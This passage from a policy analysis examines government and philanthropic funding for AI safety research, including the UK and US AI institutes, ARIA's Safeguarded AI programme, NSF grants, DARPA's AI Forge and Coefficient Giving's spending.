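The grants matter more to the field than to AISI's budget. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared the original fund with about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects that Open Philanthropy supported in 2024. The £15 million was worth about $20 million, so a single round was larger than a year of such grants from the field's biggest donor. The comparison somewhat overstates the government's contribution, because the £15 million included private money and could pay for up to two years of work. Transformer, a publication about AI,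 disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

AISI has not kept up this pace. When the UK government announced the winners in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By August, AISI said on its page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The Treasury's £120 million increase in October could pay for another round, but the announcement included no specific sum for outside grants.

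## The US center at NIST and its ten million dollars

The US center has far less money than AISI. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), and a federal loan brought its funding to about $15 million. AISI's budget for 2025-26 was £69 million, or about $92 million. The Trump administration has asked for $27 million for the center in 2027, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed only a temporary funding measure. The center lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing its tests of AI models.

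### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

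The institute's position weakened when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. It had no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris, and Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described it as bracing for changes. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety" that Axios had expected it to keep. MeriTalk quoted him complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center stayed inside NIST, which described its new role as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

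The body was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. By mid-October, the National Security Agency was using the new name in joint guidance on AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

The center has a new name, but much of its work is the same. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are also central concerns of the main private donors. But the center must also assess foreign systems, track international competition in AI and oppose what the administration considers burdensome regulation by other governments. Only part of its $10 million would therefore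 count as AI safety funding under the narrow definition.

### The $10 million and the $55 million

Congress set two sums for AI at NIST in 2026, and the larger is not the center's budget. According to the statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through the center.

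The $55 million is a minimum for the whole agency. NIST employed AI researchers long before the center existed, and many of them work on problems that few people would call AI safety. For example, NIST lists a model that finds evacuation routes from burning buildings among its recent work. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give the center less.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million or additional to it, though NIST's later figures suggest it is included. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on the 2027 budget, puts NIST's AI funding for 2026 at $56 million and treats the center's increase as part of the growth in that total. On that reading, the center gets a little under a fifth of NIST's AI funding, so reporting $55 million as the center's budget overstates it more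 than fivefold.

The center's funding has barely changed. The Associated Press puts its allocation at $10 million per year. For 2025, Congress funded the Commerce Department through a full-year continuing resolution, which generally keeps agencies at the previous year's level, instead of a new spending bill. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, Trump signed the 2026 funding law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered.

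### The loan

The center's other money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, reports that the fund lent the center $10 million over 2025 and 2026. IFP splits the loan evenly, at $5 million a year, to reach a budget of about $15 million for 2026.

The fund made the loan before Lutnick's reorganisation, for testing models and safeguards and developing good practice so that federal agencies could adopt AI securely. That purpose is narrower than the center's present one, but IFP counts the loan in full because the work overlaps with what the center does now.

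The loan and the appropriation together are a reasonable measure of what the center could spend in 2026, but a less suitable measure of how much Congress has decided to give. If the center has to repay the loan out of its own appropriation, it has only spent money from later years sooner. The loan also covered only 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it remains unspent, the center entered the fiscal year in October 2026 with about a third less money than before.

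### The 2027 request and Congress

The administration's 2027 budget request would more than double the center's appropriation. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, showed the center growing from $11 million to $28 million. IFP and the House Science Committee both put the request at $27 million instead.

The committee's breakdown probably explains the difference. The administration wants to raise total AI funding at NIST by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. Of that increase, $16.053 million would expand the center and $0.947 million would adjust NIST's existing base. Adding $16.053 million to a base of $11 million makes about $27 million. Gates and Szakal appear to have credited the center with the whole $17 million, so the smaller figure is better.

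About $11 million of the increase would pay for testing American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching frontier models and publishing evaluations, including promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The request would also fund 34 new positions.

The Trump administration has given the center a higher budget priority than its small size would suggest, which is unusual for a part of NIST. The administration wants to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, with reductions for quantum science and biotechnology. The British government did the reverse in 2025, when it planned to cut AISI while most other research budgets grew.

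The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, according to Gates and Szakal, which is less than the request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats described this as a cut of $119 million from 2026. Neither the request nor the House bill determines what the center would receive, since its money comes from within that account. But the House bill would shrink the account by about 14%, so any increase for the center would come at the expense of other NIST researchers.

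The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 funding bills later, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee backed AI research at NIST among other strategic fields.

None of this had become law by early December. The government was running on another continuing resolution, due to expire on 11 December, and negotiators had not settled funding levels for 2027, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The table shows the sums at each stage.

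| Fiscal year | The US center | All AI work at NIST | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $10m, plus about $5m of the loan | – | Full-year continuing resolution |
| 2026 | Up to $10m, plus about $5m of the loan | At least $55m | Enacted January 2026 |
| 2027 | $27m | $73m | Requested |
| 2027 | Probably a rate of about $10m a year | – | Temporary funding to 11 December 2026 |

### Bills to authorise more

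A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law, authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

An authorisation permits spending, but Congress must still appropriate the money each year, so the center could be authorised to receive $20 million and still get $10 million. The more lasting effect might be legal. The executive branch has reorganised and renamed the center as it liked, and it would have less freedom to do so if a statute established the center and defined its duties.

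The $20 million is also less than the administration has requested. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also offered and then withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

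Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, on a much broader draft that would give the center a legal basis, set safety rules for frontier models, and override many state AI laws. The center's supporters have reason to worry about the override, because a dispute over states' powers could delay a provision that passed committee with no opposing votes.

### What the assigned work would cost

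Obernolte's uncertainty about the right figure is understandable, since the center's duties have grown without a matching budget. IFP estimated the staff needed for each task that the administration gave the center in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and in Lutnick's announcement, then compared the results with AISI and other testing organisations. It arrived at $26 million a year for a limited center and $84 million for one equipped to do everything.

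The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would meet with outside groups twice a year and keep a small team for international standards. It could do little work with the intelligence agencies. The equipped version could test more models more often, study foreign AI projects with those agencies, and help run a clearinghouse where companies report attacks that use AI.

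IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, which comes to about $350,000 a person. It added 10% of staff costs for other overheads, then added 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

The table applies those percentages to the $84 million. IFP published the first four amounts and the total. The other amounts are estimates that assume the first four cover only staff.

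| Equipped center | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5m |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6m |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7m |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2m |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7m |
| Other overheads | about $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | about $7.1m |
| Computing | about $5.7m |
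| Total | $84m |

Each staff member costs about $454,000, including overheads, contracts and computing. The equipped center would have about 185 people and the limited one about 57. The 2026 appropriation of $10 million would pay for about 22 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at AISI.

IFP's assumed cost per head is very close to that in NIST's own request, which would add 34 posts for $16.053 million, or about $472,000 each. The headcount is much less certain, because IFP had to judge how many people each task needs. Some of its figures may also be a little high. The multiplier of 1.8 already covers NIST's running costs, so the extra 10% may count some of them twice. IFP also expected one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and at that ratio the total would be between $74 million and $79 million.

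Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. IFP admitted that its flat salary understates the pay of senior researchers, whom AI companies also want to hire. It expected tests to last many years without major updates, which looks optimistic because new models often do well on tests that earlier models failed only a year or two before. Computing makes up less than 7% of the total, and it could easily cost more as testers study AI agents that work for hours on a single task.

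Even with the larger budget, the center would have only about $7 million for contracts and grants combined, and at least some of that would go to specialist contractors. The nonprofits and universities that depend on private donors would gain little from it directly.

IFP also suggested ways to raise money without a larger appropriation, including a NIST Foundation that could accept private gifts. The quickest would be to move funds from other parts of NIST. IFP estimated that about 70% of NIST's research account is flexible, and the agency already has AI programmes that overlap with the center's. However, Congress restricted these transfers in the 2026 law. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies may not reallocate resources except as the law provides, and that they need the appropriations committees' approval to cut any activity listed in the accompanying report. NIST's leaders probably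 have less room to move funds than IFP implied, particularly since Congress gave the center a maximum of $10 million.

### The $850 million comparison

To show that its $84 million figure was modest, IFP wrote that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain spends on AISI.

That figure looks more than twice too high. British public spending is roughly £1.35 trillion a year, so AISI's £69 million in 2025-26 was about 0.005% of it. US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, and 0.005% of that is about $360 million. The result depends partly on which AISI budget one uses:

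| AISI's yearly budget | Same share of US federal spending |
|---|---|
| £60m (planned from 2026-27) | about $310m |
| £69m (final budget for 2025-26) | about $360m |
| £90m (average after the October 2026 increase) | about $470m |

The $850 million figure could be right only if the US budget were at least nine times Britain's. At $1.33 to the pound, it is about four times as large. British public spending includes local government, so one could argue for adding American state and local spending. That would raise the middle figure to somewhat more than $500 million, still well below IFP's figure.

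One can get a result between about $800 million and $930 million by dividing AISI's budget by only the day-to-day spending of British departments (a little over £500 billion) and applying that share to all US federal spending. But that leaves pensions and most welfare out of the British total while including them in the American one.

Even after the correction, AISI's share of public spending in 2025-26 was about 35 times the share that the US center received from its appropriation. But a share of the budget is a poor guide to what the center needs, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, whatever each government spends on pensions. AISI's actual spending is a better yardstick. IFP's $84 million is a little below AISI's $92 million, so IFP can argue for a larger center without the $850 million figure.

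### Two directors lost in four months

In 2026 the center had problems with leadership as well as money. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director and removed him within days. Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, cites Washington Post sources who said officials forced Burns out because of his past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was then in conflict.

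The rule this implies would hurt the center. People who know how to test frontier models have very often worked for the companies that build them, and IFP's plan depends on hiring such people. If a former employer's dispute with the White House can end an appointment within a week, a larger salary budget may not attract enough of them.

The next director was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Senate had confirmed Raman, a mechanical engineer,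 to lead NIST only two months earlier, and he was still doing both jobs in November.

The Associated Press reported that other staff have left too but didn't say how many, so it is hard to know whether the center still has the 20 or 30 people its funding could support. Losing even five of them would matter much more than losing five would at AISI.

The center also had little visible part in some of the government's largest decisions about AI that summer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Sizov observed that the center was not at the forefront of that dispute. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of security flaws, but did not name the center among the agencies taking part. The center may have helped behind the scenes, but both were matters of AI security, on which it was supposed to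 be the government's main source of expertise.

### The missing reports

The center had been publishing assessments of individual models. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had suddenly stopped. In November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest on the center's page.

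The center still published some work. In October it issued guidance with the National Security Agency on preparing for AI incidents. On 24 November, two weeks after the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research, the center released a draft for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is about how to measure the extra ability an AI system gives its users, for instance in making a weapon.

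The center was still explaining how others should test models, but it had apparently stopped publishing the results of its own tests. Guidance helps companies and nonprofits that do their own testing, but it cannot replace results from a government tester, especially one with access to models that outsiders cannot examine. The administration's budget request for 2027 includes money for publishing evaluations, so when it wrote the request that spring, it evidently did not plan for the center to stop publishing them.

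### Closer to the White House

The center's relationship with the White House changed during the autumn. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for leaving such work to nonpartisan experts. Burns's dismissal makes the critics' concern more credible, because it suggests that politics already affected who could lead the center. The lack of reports is weaker evidence. The reports stopped by August, but in November the former officials described the new arrangement as recent, so it may not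 be why the reports stopped.

Others hope that access to the president's staff will bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. A body with no permanent director and about $10 million a year is easy to overlook, and the White House has more power over the next budget request than NIST does. Even OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked for it to receive more funding. But the administration had requested $27 million in April, months before the reported change, and Congress has yet to provide the money, so White House support would help most if it persuaded the appropriations committees.

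Being close to the head of government doesn't necessarily silence an institute, as Burnham showed when he read publicly from AISI's November letter. But AISI's place in the Cabinet Office is official, while the US center's staff reportedly answer to the White House through an informal arrangement that began under this administration. That informality would make it hard for Congress to establish who had altered or held back a report, and easy for a future administration to end the arrangement.

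## Other national institutes and public research programmes

Outside Britain and the United States, governments have mostly set up small AI safety institutes, often inside existing organisations. Public money also reaches researchers through science agencies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for safety research in 2023, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched AI Forge, which offers universities up to about $1.5 million for a year's work.

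### The smaller institutes

Canada's institute is the easiest to compare with AISI and the US center because the government gave it dedicated funding for a fixed period. The 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year. That is somewhat less than Congress allows the US center and less than a tenth of AISI's budget.

The table shows the amounts four governments announced when they set up their institutes or funded the work behind them. Later budgets may have changed these amounts.

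| Country | Announced sum | Dates | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$50m | Five years from 2024-25 | The institute |
| Australia | A$29.9m | Announced December 2025 | Setting up the institute |
| Singapore | S$50m | Announced 2022 | The Digital Trust Centre, including other work |
| India | ₹205m | Five years from 2024 | All "safe and trusted AI" work in the national AI programme |

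At recent exchange rates the four sums add up to roughly $95 million. AISI had about as much for 2025-26 alone.

The Singaporean and Indian figures also cover more than AI safety. Singapore created the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University to work on problems like sharing data without exposing it, and only made it the national AI safety institute two years later. Much of the S$50 million therefore went to privacy research. India set its budget before it announced an institute in January 2025, and the money also covers projects on bias and privacy. This budget is about 0.2% of the national AI programme, which spends most of its money on computing power and start-ups.

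The table has no figures for Japan, South Korea, France or the EU, so it understates what governments spend. Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and South Korea placed its institute in a large electronics research institute. France linked several existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. In all three countries, the host organisations' budgets would greatly overstate spending on AI safety, while an institute's own budget could leave out staff the hosts already pay.

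The European AI Office is mainly a regulator, and only some of its staff do work comparable to AISI's. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and also promotes the European AI industry. When the European Commission set up the Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, compared with AISI's hundred or so technical experts.

Some of the Office's safety spending is easier to identify because the Commission pays outside contractors for the work. In 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, divided into lots on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Nonprofits can bid for these contracts. The €9 million is the most the Commission will pay for the specified services over the life of the contracts, not a yearly sum.

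### ARIA's £59 million programme

ARIA funds research that has a high chance of failing but could matter a great deal if it works. Its programme directors have unusual freedom to start, change and stop projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Spread evenly, the money comes to about £17 million a year, or a quarter of AISI's budget for 2025-26.

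The programme funds work on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers intended. A proof can cover every case if its assumptions hold, while ordinary tests cover only the cases that someone tries.

To use this method on a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, which might limit the probability of a blackout. An AI system would then design the software that controls the grid and produce a proof, or a similar mathematical certificate, that the software meets the specification. A small and well-understood program would check the proof. The engineers would not have to trust the AI system, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

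Anyone relying on a proof would still have to trust the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way the grid can fail, a correct proof offers no protection against that failure. Ammann accepts that large-scale verification concentrates trust in these assumptions, so part of the programme funds tools that help people write and inspect them.

ARIA's original plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and tests in areas such as energy and clinical trials. ARIA also hoped that successful tests would lead to political agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a verified "gatekeeper", which would reduce the danger from the AI itself.

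### Why ARIA changed direction

The largest single award planned in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme was for machine learning. The original call offered £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to one nonprofit. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had come to think that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

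ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It also dropped a planned second round of trials in physical systems, but the first round of projects continued. The remaining trials focus on cybersecurity. A call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them to test whether the guarantees held.

Some evidence suggests that this approach can work. An earlier DARPA programme put formally verified software into real systems, including a manned helicopter, where it withstood sustained attacks by testers. However, the proofs took so much human effort that they were hard to extend to larger systems. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

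Dalrymple stopped the competition because ARIA expected private companies to do the work without its help, which is the reverse of crowding out. ARIA requires its programmes to seek something unlikely to happen without its intervention, a test that resembles the effective altruists' preference for neglected problems. The decision was sensible by that test, but a nonprofit lost the chance of an £18 million award within months of preparing for it.

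Ammann's second reason for the change is that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, for instance by securing the software that runs critical infrastructure. This shift makes the programme harder to classify. In 2024, one could defend counting the whole £59 million as AI safety under the narrow definition. By 2026, the cybersecurity trials look more like defence against hackers who use AI than research on controlling AI, though the tools could serve both purposes.

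Despite its new focus, the programme is run by people with close ties to the AI safety field. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, has spent nearly a decade working on the risks and benefits of very powerful AI and founded Principles of Intelligence, which brought AI researchers together with neuroscientists and physicists. Public money can therefore support the field's ideas and people without going to the nonprofits that donors fund.

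### What ARIA has actually spent

The average of £17 million a year is only a rough guide to ARIA's payments. According to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026), ARIA awarded agreements worth £295 million in 2024-25 but spent only £16.5 million on research that year. In 2025-26, new agreements fell to £221 million, while research spending rose to £128.5 million. A comparison based on awards would therefore show ARIA's funding falling by a quarter in a year when its research spending rose sharply.

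ARIA spent £152.3 million in 2025-26, including staff and other costs, about 17% less than the £184 million Parliament had authorised. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit because it adjusts projects as results come in. This probably applies to Safeguarded AI too, so the £59 million is better read as the amount ARIA has set aside than as a forecast of the programme's final cost.

ARIA could easily afford a successor after 2027, since the government plans to more than double its budget by 2029-30. DSIT also left open further increases if good investments arise. But none of that growth is reserved for AI safety, and a new programme would depend on whether ARIA appoints or keeps a director who wants to run one.

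### Open Philanthropy's money at the NSF

NSF, the main US funder of university research outside medicine, opened its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, before Britain announced its Frontier AI Taskforce. According to *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, NSF announced the programme after a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. The post described Open Philanthropy's support as essential.

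Open Philanthropy recommended its $5 million as a grant to NSF, which was to distribute it to research projects. The call also lists Good Ventures as a partner, but that is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so there was probably no second donation. A total for public spending should therefore include only $15 million of the $20 million.

Under the rules in NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF managed the review process and chose the projects. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews and read proposals, panel summaries and unsigned comments, and they would receive the projects' annual and final reports. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

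Under this arrangement, Open Philanthropy had less say over its $5 million than it would have had as a direct funder. In return, it gained access to NSF's reviewers and to university researchers who might never have applied to a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. It could also influence the competition's subject before applications arrived. The call was for research on detecting unexpected behaviour and on inspecting the internal logic of trained models. Its examples of unsafe behaviour included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to what alignment researchers mean by a misaligned AI.

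NSF also tried to keep out ordinary AI research, excluding projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate at standard tasks. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that this left a large gap, since a project could still produce insights more useful for building powerful AI than for making it safe. The call also excluded research on securing AI systems against attackers, a subject that both AISI and the US center now treat as central.

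Applicants could ask for up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they tested their ideas on a working system. NSF set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It expected to make about nine awards in each of two years and planned to spend $10 million from each year's budget.

### What the programme paid for

In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of almost $1 million each. Most were about machines that move or control physical equipment. A team at the University of Virginia set out to find rare situations that make self-driving cars fail. Researchers at Princeton proposed a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when the robot is about to do something unsafe. A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked mainly on power systems.

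Only two of the 11 project descriptions are mainly about generative AI. Harvard researchers planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Illinois planned to check and enforce limits on what AI systems generate.

The mix resulted naturally from a broad call to American engineering departments, where many people already studied the safety of robots and vehicles. Some of that work could apply to other AI systems. For instance, a method that warns a self-driving car that its surroundings differ from its training data might also help a chatbot recognise an unfamiliar question. But Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI, and most of the projects were not closely related to the scenarios that concerned it.

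The programme's size impressed people in the field at the time. One reader of the LessWrong post compared the $20 million with the $10 million to $50 million spent on AI safety worldwide in 2020. That comparison makes the programme look larger than it was, because its money would be spread over roughly five years, at about $4 million a year. NSF's awards last for three or four years, and the second set was due to start about a year after the first.

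It is also hard to say how much of the public money was new. If the grant led NSF to spend $15 million on safety that it would otherwise have spent on unrelated research, each dollar from Open Philanthropy brought in three more. But NSF already funded research on robots, control systems and reliable machine learning. Some of the 11 teams could probably have won grants from its ordinary programmes, and in those cases the partnership changed only how the spending was classified.

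The partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy did not become a permanent source of funding. NSF has since archived the programme, although existing projects continue. One NSF award, for tests on small self-driving cars, is credited to the partnership in its award record and appears to run until July 2027.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is closer to the private donors' interests. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, it will fund university research on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (keeping AI systems reliable when someone tries to make them fail). DARPA and NSF developed the programme with the US center. The Pentagon thus treats AI control, which Open Philanthropy supported early on, as a national security matter.

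The government's argument for funding this work is also similar to the donors'. When DARPA launched the programme on 1 June 2026, it explained in *AI Forge* (2026) that many problems important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. AI companies nevertheless helped set the agenda. Eight worked with Pentagon and intelligence agency officials on the report that defines the problems, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*.

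That announcement described awards ranging from $750,000 to $3 million or more. For the first competition, however, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the website that hosts the programme, gives a limit of $1.5 million per project for 12 months of work, including salaries and overheads. Computing is extra, so a project that needs a lot of it could be worth considerably more.

Universities submit short proposals, and a governing council invites some of them to present before it picks the winners. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications and contracts. The 13 government sponsors include the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command as well as the US center, so the council may well prefer research with military uses.

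Seven awards at the limit would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than Congress gave the US center for all of 2026. If AI Forge makes even 10 or 20 awards in each competition, and holds competitions about every six months as planned, it could soon fund more outside research than the center could from its own appropriation.

Few of the private donors' existing grantees can apply to AI Forge directly. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can enter one proposal per competition. A nonprofit such as Redwood would have to join as a university's subcontractor. Lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, which excludes many people in a field that recruits worldwide. AI Forge will therefore mostly fund different people than the donors do.

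One year is also short for university research. A department that hires a doctoral student for an AI Forge project will need other money for the rest of the degree, whereas NSF's earlier programme paid for three or four years. But shorter awards suit a subject that changes quickly, and let sponsors drop weak projects sooner.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about AI Forge. In August 2026, however, GovSignals still listed no active projects, so AI Forge was then only planned spending.

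### Why national totals are hard to find

Named programmes account for only part of the public money for AI safety research, and much of the rest is in general science budgets. In Britain, DSIT plans to give UKRI £38.6 billion over the four years to March 2030, with no separate line for AI safety. One percent of that would be £386 million, more than AISI will receive over the same period even with the October 2026 increase. A small error in estimating the share of UKRI's budget that goes to AI safety could therefore change the British total more than any decision about AISI's funding.

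The US National Science Foundation requested $729 million for AI in fiscal year 2025 (Rutgers, 2025), but most of it had no special connection with safety. The request covered everything from education to research institutes that use AI in other sciences.

Searching for the word "safety" can overstate public funding for AI safety. For example, NSF's Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems programme gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each to look for weaknesses in freely available software. Counting these grants would wrongly add as much as $12 million to the AI safety total.

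A search limited to programmes named for AI safety would undercount public funding for it. For example, the NSF award record for *Controlling Generative Models*, a $594,753 project at Cornell, lists advancing AI safety among the project's benefits. NSF funds the project through Robust Intelligence, a general AI research programme, so a total of the safety programmes would omit it.

The definition of safety can matter even more than the search method. The table counts NSF's funding in three ways. The third assumes that the two generative AI projects in the 2023 programme received average awards.

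| What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| All AI funding requested for 2025 | $729m |
| First round of the safe learning programme | $10.9m |
| Only the two generative AI projects in that round | about $2m |

The narrow definition excludes about four-fifths of a programme that NSF created specifically for AI safety, but it probably includes most of AI Forge, which NSF describes as a national security programme. A programme's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its work would interest a donor such as Coefficient Giving.

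Sorting ARIA's programmes, for example, would take a lot of judgement. Besides Safeguarded AI, the agency funds a programme to help AI agents negotiate with one another securely, which some people would count as safety research. It is also spending £50 million on a laboratory to make large AI systems cheaper to run. Cheaper computing could help safety researchers, but it would also help everyone building more capable AI, and few donors worried about catastrophic risks would count it as safety spending.

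Multi-year grants also make yearly spending hard to compare, as they do with foundations. NSF committed the full Cornell grant at the start, although the work runs from September 2025 to August 2028.

A reliable national figure would require someone to read individual grant descriptions, decide what share of each grant counts, and publish the result as a range. Even that would miss safety research that universities pay for out of their general income. For now, the sums for institutes and named programmes give a minimum for public spending under a broad definition, but may be too high under a narrow one.

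## Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. In September 2026, it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Other analysts' counts of its giving range from less than a tenth of its own totals to somewhat above them, because they include different kinds of grants and the public database is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's published reasons for growing so fast do not include government spending on AI safety.

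### Where the money comes from

Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, grew into GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and then Coefficient Giving. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving's employees find and check the grants. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that they have directed about $7 billion since 2014. That total covers about a dozen causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

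Legally, Coefficient Giving often recommends a grant and another body awards it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists these bodies as Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (accounts that donors use to recommend gifts), a public charity, and a social welfare organisation called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Adding up Good Ventures' own filings would therefore miss some of the money.

### Choosing and approving grants

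Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, a document for prospective donors, describes how staff first choose causes, then look for the most cost-effective grants within each one, using both numerical models and judgement. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any of the organisation's funds, and that if it doesn't, money should move to the fund where it would do more. This principle is easier to apply to malaria nets, whose effects researchers can measure, than to AI safety, where the main benefit would be that a catastrophe doesn't happen, so the size of the AI budget must depend heavily on judgement.

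Most of Coefficient Giving's AI grants start with its staff's own research instead of an application, according to Manifund. But it takes applications for training programmes, events and other fieldbuilding, and its technical safety team published a detailed call for research proposals in early 2025. The team made more than 200 grants that year, totalling $157 million, or a little under $800,000 each on average.

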